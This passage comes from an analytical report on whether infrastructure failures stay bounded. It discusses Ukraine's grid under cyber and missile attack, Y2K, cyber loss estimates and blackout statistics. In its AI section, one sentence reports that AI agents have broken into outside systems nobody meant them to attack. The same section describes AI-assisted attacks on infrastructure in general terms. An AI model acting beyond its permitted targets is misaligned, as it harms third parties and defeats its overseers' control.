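Rationing would keep people with cash from emptying the shelves before anyone else got there. Paper ration cards need no network, although printing and distributing them could take more than a week if nobody had prepared. The state could also buy the food and give it away. At SEK 1,000 per adult, feeding eight million adults would cost about SEK 8 billion a week, which a rich country could afford for months.

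For these reasons, a payment failure alone would probably not stop the food supply in a country with a working government. The first week would be the worst because emergency measures take time to organize, and it would be especially hard for people without cash or an offline card. A failure that also took down communications would be much more dangerous. Supermarkets order stock and direct lorries over data networks, so shelves could empty however customers paid, and officials would struggle to organize a response.

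Payment failures can also spread widely, because many countries use the same card networks and terminals. In May 2022 a software fault disabled a common model of card terminal in shops across Germany for days. The shops stayed open and took cash. Offline authorization also needs a working terminal, so it would not protect shoppers against this kind of fault.

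## Ukraine's power grid: deliberate attack compared with accident

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within six hours. Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage since October 2022, and in 2025 Ukrainian households went without power for more than a fifth of the year. The grid still works because crews keep repairing it and other countries supply electricity and equipment. But an attacker, unlike a storm or a software fault, can strike again after each repair, so a deliberate attack may be more likely than an accident to cause a permanent failure.

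### The cyberattacks of 2015 and 2016

A cyberattack on 23 December 2015 hit three regional electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took between one and six hours. The International Energy Agency's report *Energy System Resilience* describes the attack as the first confirmed cyberattack to disrupt a power grid. A second attack, on 17 December 2016, shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's power for a little over an hour. Western governments attribute both attacks to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence.

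Neither attack destroyed the equipment that carries the power, and Ukrainian staff still knew how to run a substation without computers. Britain's grid operator relies on the same kind of manual fallback when it rates a delay to its restoration software as nearly harmless.

Cyberattacks on the grid have achieved little more during the war. The IEA cites an estimate of more than 660 cyber incidents in Ukraine since January 2022, 38 of them aimed at the energy sector. An attack planned for April 2022 would have cut off power to an estimated two million people, but Ukraine discovered and stopped it. According to the IEA, no publicly reported cyberattack on Ukrainian energy since the invasion has had a strategically significant effect. It credits layered defences, the separation of control systems from office networks, and quick sharing of information with other countries. Another reason may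 be that Russia could destroy a power station with a missile, so it had less reason to spend months preparing to switch one off.

### The missile and drone campaign

*Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* tracks Ukraine's available generating capacity in gigawatts (GW). Winter demand can reach 18 GW.

| Date | Available capacity |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 GW |
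| Mid-2024 | 12 GW |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 GW |
| After that winter's strikes | Less than 10 GW |

Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022, rather than bombing, caused 6 GW of the loss, according to the research project Green Deal Ukraina. In August 2026 the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80% of Ukraine's capacity since 2022 (bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*). His figure is compatible with the table because it is based on a larger pre-war total and "damaged" can include plants that crews have since repaired.

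Households had no power for 1,951 hours in 2025, or more than five hours a day on average. The shortage was worse in January 2026, when demand reached 18 GW and the system could supply only about 11 GW. Some areas, including parts of Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours or more a day.

Many Ukrainian cities heat their apartment buildings with hot water from central plants, many of which also generate electricity. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that on several occasions about 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment buildings had no heat for days, affecting an estimated two million people. Strikes in early February destroyed one plant and left about 1,100 buildings with no heat supply. Many homes cooled to 12°C. Workers had to drain the pipes in unheated buildings, and the pipes often burst when refilled with hot water.

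The damaged grid also became more prone to failures of its own, and the harsh winter made this worse. On 31 January a cascade of outages spread across seven Ukrainian regions and into Moldova.

Supply improved in the spring, and from mid-March some days had no restrictions. The attacks intensified again in the autumn. Russia launched more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November, according to Ukrainian officials cited in ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). By then most regions had scheduled power cuts, and one elderly woman in Kyiv had electricity for only a few hours a day. On 4 December the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions, according to *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026).

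| | People affected | Duration | Services lost | Deaths | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack of 2015 | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Electricity | None reported | Staff switched the power back on by hand |
| Cyberattack of 2016 | Customers using about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity | A little over an hour | Electricity | None reported | Staff switched the power back on by hand |
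| Missile and drone campaign since October 2022 | Most of the country | Repeated outages over four years | Electricity, heating, water and, at times, communications | Unknown | It continues, though repairs and imports have ended individual outages |

Counting the deaths caused by the blackouts would be harder than it was in Puerto Rico, because war and mass emigration have changed both the population and its normal death rate.

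### What kept the system working

Repair crews have to restore equipment faster than Russia destroys it, and last winter they could not. In March the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported that Russia had damaged more than 9 GW of capacity since October. Crews had partly restored 3.5 GW, and small new plants had added about 0.9 GW. The share that Ukraine had replaced was therefore at most:

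(3.5 + 0.9) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.49

While this ratio stays below one, the grid keeps shrinking. Warmer weather lowered demand, which gave Ukraine time to catch up. The government planned to restore 6.2 of the lost 9 GW before the next heating season (Delo.ua, *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*). But in September a former head of the grid operator said Ukraine could generate only 60% of the electricity it needed (Bondarenko, 2026, *Произвести можно 60 % от потребности*).

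Crews have been much more successful at reconnecting customers than at rebuilding power stations. According to OSW, they can usually repair drone damage within about a dozen hours. They restored power to almost 15 million customers in November 2026 (h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026)), though this figure probably counts many customers more than once. The IEA found that it helped to employ repair staff directly instead of hiring contractors, and to train them for several jobs.

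The crews also needed parts, and foreign partners sent 114 shipments of equipment, weighing about 1,700 tonnes, during the period covered by the ministry's March report. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that engineers could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltage levels. Many other donations needed extra engineering work before they would fit. Compatible equipment is running out because Russian strikes keep destroying what remains of the world's Soviet-era stock. Ukrainian officials quoted by the Razumkov Centre (2026), a research institute in Kyiv, give some of the credit to spare equipment that the country had stockpiled, sometimes ahead of schedule.

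Imports from the European Union and Moldova covered about 20% of Ukraine's electricity consumption during the winter. They rose from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November 2025 to 1.26 million in February 2026. February's imports averaged about 1.9 GW, and by March the cross-border lines could carry at most 2.45 GW. Hungary supplied nearly half of the February total. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop exporting electricity in a dispute over Russian oil, but neither did.

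Small generators survived the attacks better than large ones. The IEA reports that Russia damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity, meaning small plants spread across the country. Kharkiv used small heating plants and heat pumps when its central system failed, and the IEA judged it better prepared than Kyiv even though it is close to the front. Small plants may be less safe than the 7% figure suggests, because Russia had little reason to attack them while larger targets remained. It might do so if they became the main source of supply. Many of them also need fuel. Ukraine imports nearly all its petrol and diesel, and those imports rose sharply in the winter, apparently because people were running generators.

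Load shedding kept the power system running while supply was short. The grid operator cut off customers in turn, following published schedules. Demand was also lower because the war had closed or destroyed factories. In *Lessons from last winter*, Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann (2026) conclude that Ukraine avoided a system collapse but that its grid remains highly vulnerable.

Like Cuba's shortage, Ukraine's grid failure is not a bounded failure, because attacks keep causing new damage. It is also far below civilization scale. The government works, most services run for part of the day, and the countries supplying electricity and transformers are not under attack.

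### How an attack differs from an accident

Unlike a storm, an attacker can wait until a site is repaired and then hit it again. Russia also often strikes a site twice in quick succession, which endangers the crews who arrive after the first explosion. On 2 December 2026 an attack in Kyiv killed three energy workers, and other attacks injured ten in Kyiv and two other regions (h.ua's *Російські атаки пошкодили енергетику в шести областях* (2026)). Air-raid alerts delay repairs even when no crew is hit. Repeated attacks therefore lengthen restoration by adding damage and slowing each repair.

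An attacker can also choose targets that are hard to replace. Hurricane Maria brought down power lines wherever the wind was strong enough, whereas Russia, which knows Ukraine's Soviet-built grid in detail, has concentrated on substations. Many of these connect important power stations to the rest of the country. An undamaged power station cannot supply anyone without its substation, and a substation's large transformers are expensive and slow to replace. The attacker can choose the timing too. OSW warned in April that Russia might hold back during the summer and then destroy the repaired plants in autumn, too late to rebuild them before winter.

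The usual test of a secure grid, the loss of a single part, rests on the assumption that two important parts will rarely fail together by chance. Suppose that each of three substations has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same day is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

An attacker with enough missiles can aim at all three, so the calculation no longer applies. Russia struck 12 Ukrainian regions in a single night in mid-November 2026. A common-mode failure can also hit many sites together, as the cold did in Texas, but an attacker can hit sites that have nothing in common. The extreme case would be a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which could damage electrical equipment across a very large area.

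An attack prepared in secret lacks the warning that often comes before a natural disaster. Forecasters track a hurricane for days, which gives companies time to move crews and fill fuel tanks. The hackers who cut off Ukraine's power in 2015 had been inside the electricity companies' networks for months. In February 2022, hackers disabled Viasat's satellite internet modems an hour before Russia invaded, when Ukraine most needed to communicate. But large preparations are hard to hide completely. Ukraine discovered the cyberattack planned for April 2022 in time, and in October 2026 it said it had intercepted a document describing Russia's plans to cripple the grid that winter (The Irish Times' *Russia plans most powerful blow yet to freeze Ukraine this winter* (2026)).

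These advantages could let an attacker keep a grid broken, which an accident is very unlikely to do. To reach civilization scale, an attacker would also have to cut off the outside help that has kept Ukraine's grid running. That would mean attacking the countries that send Ukraine electricity and parts, and any countries that then came to their aid.

### Why attacks may stay limited

People have predicted for decades that a cyberattack would cause society to collapse, but none has. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects such predictions. In 1994 the writer Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. A 2010 book by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagines a cyberattack that disables or destroys all major American infrastructure in 15 minutes and kills thousands.

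Lawson accepts, for the sake of argument, that hackers could disable infrastructure on this scale, and asks whether society would then fall apart. He compares the prediction of collapse with early theories of military aviation. In the 1920s, writers such as the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart thought industrial societies were so interdependent that bombing could quickly paralyse them. The quick victories they expected did not come, and Lawson argues that modern societies are much more resilient than such writers assumed. In his later book, *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, he maintains that no cyberattack has come close to the feared effects. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts, including some caused by cyberattacks, and also thinks fears of unrest may be misplaced.

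Ukraine's experience strongly supports Lawson's argument, because four years of bombing have done far more damage than any cyberattack and Ukrainian society still functions. But Ukraine has had outside help throughout. Lawson also draws on disaster sociology, which offers little evidence about how societies cope with months without power or aid.

Cost also limits deliberate attacks on infrastructure. Russia used about 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones against Ukraine's energy infrastructure in 2025, according to Ukraine's energy ministry, but did not permanently disable the grid. Ukraine's own drone campaign against Russian oil refineries costs about $1 billion a month by some estimates, according to bne IntelliNews. Few states could pay for such a campaign against one large country, and none has tried it against many at once.

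Cyberattacks cost far less but are harder to use well. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, explains why their results have been so modest. An attacker who works through someone else's computers has to understand them and stay hidden, and Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Learning enough to cause serious damage takes a long time, and hurrying makes mistakes and discovery more likely. More severe effects are also more likely to go beyond what the attacker intended.

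NotPetya shows how attackers can lose control of an attack. Russian military hackers released the destructive software against Ukrainian organizations in June 2017, and it spread around the world within hours. It disrupted shipping and drug production, reached companies in Russia, and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a US government estimate. The Viasat attack also spread beyond Ukraine. A German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines, and tens of thousands of customers in other European countries lost their connections.

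A government that wants to win a war has good reason to avoid such side effects, because they can harm its own economy or bring other countries into the conflict. Attackers who wanted to cause as much harm as possible would not have this reason for restraint, so Maschmeyer's argument is less reassuring about them. It still applies to the time and skill they would need.

Retaliation has so far failed to protect Ukraine's grid. In October 2026 President Trump announced an "energy ceasefire", but Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, counted 76 Russian attacks on energy facilities in the following week (Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*). Ukraine held back its own strikes at first, then resumed them. In November Zelensky said the strikes had disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity, but the Russian attacks continued.

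Deterrence may work better outside an existing war. Russia has not bombed the power stations in Poland or Romania that help supply Ukraine, presumably because both countries belong to NATO. Attackers also usually want something short of general collapse. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a military analyst at the British institute RUSI, told ABC News that Russia's aim was "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". A government with such an aim can stop when it gets what it wants or decides it cannot, so a political agreement could end the damage, as one did in Tigray. This restraint depends on the victim knowing who attacked and on the attacker having something to lose.

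### What AI changes

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper to prepare and easier to repeat. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) summarizes the centre's findings that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used existing methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

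On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Targeting a power company is far less serious than causing a blackout, and Ukraine has endured much worse than a blackout that staff can end by hand within hours.

AI's greatest effect may be to increase the number of places one group can attack. The 2015 and 2016 operations each needed skilled people to study particular companies for months. If AI agents could do much of that work, a small group might prepare attacks on hundreds of companies in the time it once needed for three. This would ease Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and intensity. It would not necessarily improve control, since AI agents have already broken into outside systems that nobody meant them to attack.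 Busy, persistent attacks may also be easier to notice than those of a few patient intruders, and defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Attackers using AI would still need to destroy physical equipment to cause lasting damage. Ukraine's longest outages came from wrecked power stations and substations. A purely digital attack could have a similar effect only if it damaged machinery, or if staff no longer knew how to work without their software.

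A weakness that many sectors share, called a common-mode weakness, could matter more than a larger number of attacks. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on 5 December, reports that the two AI companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps data secret and confirms who sent it. Banks use it to authorize payments, and equipment makers use it to prove that a software update is genuine. A cryptographic method that an attacker could break would therefore be a common-mode weakness, and better security at any one company might not remove it.

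The companies did not name the affected methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The British cyber agency confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned methods now in use, but it also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

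In this case the discoverers warned the US government before announcing anything, and replacements already exist. Both companies plan to finish switching to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. The switch will be harder for power stations and water works, because much of their control equipment stays in service for decades and some of it is difficult to update. The weaknesses may not stay secret that long, since two companies found such flaws independently and others could too.

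## The year 2000 computer problem: the case that incentives and engineering keep failures bounded

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that could not handle dates after 1999. Many people feared that power, water and banking would fail around the world on the same night, but on 1 January 2000 almost everything kept working. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great. Either explanation supports the view that infrastructure failures stay bounded, but the two imply different outcomes for a similar flaw that nobody noticed until it struck.

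### One fault in many unrelated machines

Programmers in the 1960s often stored a year as two digits because computer memory was expensive. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that the habit lasted because few of them expected their programs to survive until 2000. In 1999 such a program could correctly work out the age of someone born in 1965:

99 − 65 = 34

A year later it would get:

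00 − 65 = −65

A bank card that expired in 2000 could also appear to have expired in 1900. The fault was a common-mode weakness, meaning that the same flaw was present in unconnected systems, including accounting software, lifts, factory controllers and medical equipment. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under the United Nations, warned that a backup controller usually had the same design as the main one and would fail with it.

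The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, but then every system that exchanged dates with the repaired one had to change too. Many companies chose a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program reads 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Nobody knows how many of these programs are still running and will misread dates when their window ends.

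Officials took the threat seriously. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the issue, said he did not know whether the problem would be "a bump in the road" or would cause a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The most serious predictions were about chips embedded in physical equipment, which were hard to find and harder to fix. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

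### What the repairs cost and what still failed

The US Commerce Department put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, but they are weak. The Senate committee attributed the highest one to a *Newsweek* journalist.

Hundreds of faults still appeared after midnight. Wind-shear alarms failed at six American airports, and technicians restarted the last of them in just over two hours. About 900 families in a South Korean town lost their heating. A mistake in the Pentagon's own repair left it unable to process any data from some intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and with very little data for several days. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries.

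In the most harmful case he describes, software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The error went undetected until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

The date change therefore affected small, scattered groups of people, usually for minutes or days. The services they lost included heating, card payments and some medical tests. Neither Thomas nor the Senate committee reports any deaths. Staff fixed most of the failures by restarting equipment, entering dates by hand or installing a correction.

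### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Thomas, who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, believes they did. His best evidence comes from tests. When the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers to 1 January 2000, the reactor shut down. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car factory, the security system malfunctioned and nobody could get in or out. A related fault had already caused damage at an aluminium smelter on 31 December 1996, when control software that could not handle the 366th day of a leap year shut the plant down. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to override the software by hand.

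A reactor that shuts down is working as designed, and one shutdown would rarely endanger a grid. Several in the same minute might, since Spain's grid collapsed in 2025 after losing about a tenth of its generation. These tests show that the fault was real and could have caused serious local failures, but not how many essential systems had it. When the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, only about three had a date problem.

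The economist John Quiggin argued before the date change that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most organizations could safely have waited for faults to appear and then corrected them, a policy he calls "fix on failure". Many had already entered their 2000 financial year during 1999 without serious trouble. The consulting firm Gartner had predicted that about 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Quiggin reasoned that because no critical system had failed in 1999, the best forecast was that none would fail in 2000.

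That argument works better for accounting software than for industrial controllers, which follow the calendar instead of the financial year. Gartner itself expected failures of embedded systems to peak at the date change. But Quiggin had a separate reason to doubt that these systems were dangerous. A device that reset its date with every battery change would soon have failed if it needed the correct date.

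### What the countries that spent little can show

Some countries that made few repairs still avoided major failures, which suggests that the repairs were not what prevented a worldwide disaster. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999. American and Australian officials planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that people were warned against travel to Italy and Russia. Neither country had a major failure. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January 2000 with few problems.

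Italy had done some work, however. The market research firm IDC estimated that in 1999 the United States spent about $195 per telephone line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The number of lines was a rough measure of how much each country relied on computers. Italy spent half as much per line as the United States that year, but the comparison leaves out earlier years, when American companies were already working hard on the problem. The full American bill was $100 billion, or about $580 for each of the country's 172 million lines. If Italy did most of its spending in 1999, it spent about a sixth as much per line.

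Latecomers also got more for their money. Repair tools improved so much that the cost fell from one or two dollars per line of code to a few cents. Multinational companies corrected equipment in every country where they operated, and a supplier that repaired a product for American customers could send the same correction to Italy. Quiggin replies that this is hard to reconcile with the official claim that every device needed checking. He adds that if borrowing other countries' repairs was enough, Australia could have done it too. But not every country could have relied on borrowed repairs, because someone had to make the first ones.

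The record of foreign failures is also incomplete. On the international reporting website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had found some in many of them. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Bennett told the Senate many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss their problems. People could have kept a faulty payroll quiet for that reason, but they could not have hidden a national blackout.

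The comparison therefore shows that countries could avoid disaster without spending as much as the United States did, but not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Both sides are probably partly right. The repairs prevented many local failures and some serious ones, while the predictions of general collapse overestimated how often physical equipment depended on the date. Thomas himself concludes that systems were less tightly linked than people feared.

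The year 2000 problem was also unusually easy to manage for a common-mode weakness. Engineers knew the cause and the deadline years in advance, could test for the problem by changing a clock, and faced no attacker trying to exploit it. An undiscovered fault in widely used control software would have none of these advantages. Only the looser links between systems and the ability to repair them afterwards would limit the damage.

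### Why infrastructure failures usually stop

Several protections make a failure likely to stay bounded even without a warning. Engineers design much infrastructure to stop safely when it fails. Quiggin gives the example of level-crossing barriers, which drop when they lose power and keep cars off the track. But a safe response in one place can cause trouble in another. When a relay disconnects an overloaded power line, the line's current moves at once to other lines, some far away, as Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) explain in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*. Safety devices also cannot respond to failures they do not detect, such as the one in the British hospital software, which kept running and gave plausible but wrong answers.

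Regional separation limits how far a cascade can spread. The grids of the eastern United States, the western United States and Texas have only limited direct-current links between them, so one can collapse without bringing down the others. But a separate grid also gets less help when it fails, a risk Texas faced in 2021 when its grid nearly collapsed.

Companies must also follow reliability rules. These were voluntary in the United States until Congress made them mandatory after the 2003 blackout, and regulators can now fine a company more than $1 million a day for a violation. Such rules work best against failures that somebody has foreseen. Dobson and colleagues note that large blackouts tend to involve rare or unexpected combinations of failures, because operators already prepare for the likely ones.

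Fear of blame gives companies another reason to prevent failures. In the 1990s auditors warned that they might not approve the accounts of clients whose systems could fail in 2000. Quiggin thinks the threat of lawsuits led English-speaking countries to spend too much, because nobody expected to be sued for excessive caution. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Representative Stephen Horn argued company boards would not have permitted wasteful spending, but those boards also had reason to fear lawsuits.

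Power companies usually have too little incentive to spend money on preventing blackouts, because most of the cost falls on people who cannot recover it from them. A tenant in New York who fell on an unlit staircase during the 1977 blackout sued the power company, Con Edison. Another case had established the company's gross negligence, but in 1985 the state's highest court ruled that it owed him nothing because his landlord was the customer for the building's common areas. The court wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits.

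Neighbours often send crews and equipment, as mainland power companies did after Hurricane Maria, but they can only do so if they have people to spare. For the date change, emergency managers in all 50 American states were on duty simultaneously for the first time. If the worst predictions had come true, each state would have needed its own staff at home.

Manual operation helped some countries that had started their repairs late, and it ended the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. It requires staff who remember how to do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine tasks that give people practice, then leaves them to handle the emergencies. Regular drills can preserve the skill, but they cost money every year and may seem unnecessary when the software is reliable.

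Finally, governments and companies learn from failures and change their rules, though this can be slow. After a freeze in 2011, federal staff recommended better cold protection for Texas power stations, but many were still unprepared ten years later. Large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006.

Dobson and colleagues explain this by noting that improvements after a blackout give the grid more spare capacity, but demand then grows, and companies have a financial reason to use that capacity. The grid slowly returns to a state in which one failure can lead to many. In their simplified model, some measures that prevent small blackouts eventually make large ones more frequent. A grid operator could avoid this by protecting its spare capacity from commercial pressure.

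### What cyber catastrophes have cost

Insurance research provides further evidence that failures of shared software stay bounded. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects cost estimates for 24 cyber incidents since 1998 that each affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices. Together they cost about $356 billion, an average of $14.8 billion each, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. The cyber losses have also become smaller over time, with 82% of the total coming from 1998 to 2004.

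The incidents include one accident, the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Johansmeyer puts its cost at only $1.7 billion. Elsewhere, Johansmeyer argues that cyber damage costs less because it is easier to reverse. A hurricane leaves tens of thousands of places that need physical repair, and debris may block the roads to them, whereas engineers can often restore software from a copy.

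Johansmeyer describes the data as poor. Many estimates came from popular articles, and others came from mi2g, a consultancy that gave no method and was accused of spreading fear. Published loss estimates for NotPetya, the destructive Russian software of 2017, range from $3 billion to $57 billion. If the estimates are exaggerated, his case is stronger, because the true losses were even smaller. But some of the estimates he chose may be too low. He uses an original estimate of $4 billion for the WannaCry attack of 2017, while the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites about $8 billion.

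Johansmeyer also has a commercial interest in the subject. He describes himself in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) as a reinsurance broker who studies how exaggerated fears keep money out of cyber insurance.

More importantly, a list of past losses contains only attacks and accidents that stopped. None destroyed much physical equipment or kept a grid down for weeks, which is the case that matters most here. Money is also a bad measure of a threat to life, since an outage in a poor region can kill many people while causing little insured loss. And the list ends in 2024, before the rise in attacks that use AI agents.

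### How much rarer is a blackout ten times larger?

Blackouts have a better statistical record. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, studied 22 years of reports, from 1984 to 2006. They measured each blackout by the demand that lost supply. Above a certain size, the figures roughly follow a power law:

share of blackouts larger than x = constant × x^(−α)

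The exponent α determines how quickly events become less frequent as their size increases. Multiplying the size by ten divides the frequency by 10^α. If α is 1, blackouts above 10,000 MW would be a tenth as frequent as those above 1,000 MW.

Many familiar quantities thin out much faster than this. Suppose instead that the frequency halved with every additional 1,000 MW, which is an exponential decline. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 MW would take nine halvings:

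(1/2)^9 = 1/512

The table compares this decline with the exponents that Carreras and colleagues estimated.

| Pattern | Blackouts above 1,000 MW for each one above 10,000 MW |
|---|---|
| Eastern grid, α = 0.82 | About 7 |
| Western grid, α = 0.98 | About 10 |
| All North America, α = 1.16 | About 14 |
| Exponential decline | 512 |

Statisticians call the slower pattern a heavy tail. The fit is poor for the eastern grid, but other researchers have found similar tails in Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. Carreras and colleagues also calculate that, at the western grid's average recorded rate, 200 years would include 243 blackouts above 1,000 MW and 18 above 10,000 MW, or about one above 10,000 MW every 11 years.

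Larger blackouts also tend to last longer. The team estimates that duration grows with the square root of size, so a blackout ten times larger does about 32 times (10^1.5) as much damage. If it is a tenth as frequent, it still contributes about three times as much to expected damage. An operator that prevented only small and medium blackouts would therefore leave most of the risk.

### Why the record cannot show an upper limit

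The largest western blackout in the record cut off 30,390 MW. A blackout of the whole western grid would cut off about 150,000 MW, and none has ever happened. If the power law continued that far, such an event would be about 15 times rarer than one above 10,000 MW:

11 years × 15 = 165 years

A 22-year record would then have about an 88% chance of containing no complete blackout. It would also contain none if a complete blackout were practically impossible, so the record hardly helps to distinguish the two possibilities. Carreras and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that theoretical models are consistent with either one. Even the 11-year figure is based on only two or three real blackouts and assumes that the grid has not changed.

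Researchers disagree about why the distribution of blackout sizes has a heavy tail. Dobson and colleagues attribute it to grids slowly returning to a stressed state. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, confirm the tail but argue that the times between blackouts do not fit that theory. Carreras and colleagues reply that those times reflect the storms and faults that start blackouts, not the state of the grid. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, offer the simpler explanation that a few cities are far larger than the rest, and a blackout is large when it includes one of them.

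These theories have different implications for the largest blackouts. If city sizes explain the tail, a blackout of the whole grid need not follow the same pattern as the loss of one big city. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) describes models in which a cascade either stops almost at once or takes down a large part of the grid. In a grid like that, a long series of small blackouts would give little warning of a huge one.

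The danger of a failure also depends on how long it lasts, not only on its size. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites a study of 14 years of restoration times at an operator in the northwestern United States. A power law fitted those times best, but it somewhat underestimated how common the longest restorations were. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that a power law described only the longest 17% of European restoration times. Neither result covers failures that cross from one continent to another. A cascade on the western American grid cannot spread through wires to Europe, so a wider failure would need a shared flaw, a coordinated attack or several global systems failing together.

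### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These are systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, with little slack between them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand in time.

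Perrow thought that more safety equipment may not help, because it adds new interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, because unexpected problems require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders at once.

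A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Air traffic controllers, the crews of American aircraft carriers and the staff of a large power company ran complex, dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and checked one another's work. They also resolved Perrow's conflict in practice. Crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency the person who knew most about the problem took charge, whatever their rank.

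Both theories are hard to test, because Perrow can say that an organization with a good record has not had its accident yet, and his critics can say that any organization that had one was not reliable enough. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses that outsiders had known little about, and safety measures had caused some of them. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, though Perrow's critics could still point out that no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred.

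The year 2000 problem fits Perrow's theory less well than people expected, because the links between companies were fairly loose. A supplier with a broken computer could take orders by telephone, and its customers had some stock. Companies have since reduced that slack in many places by keeping less stock and moving orders, payments and controls onto shared software.

Perrow's theory addresses whether accidents happen but not whether systems recover from them. A grid could have a "normal accident" every decade and recover each time. The research on reliable organizations is more useful on recovery because it identifies what people need to handle the unexpected, above all practice and the authority to act. Operators who let software make most decisions can keep both only if they continue to train people to take over and allow them to do it.

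## The crises of 2008: the theory of synchronous failure

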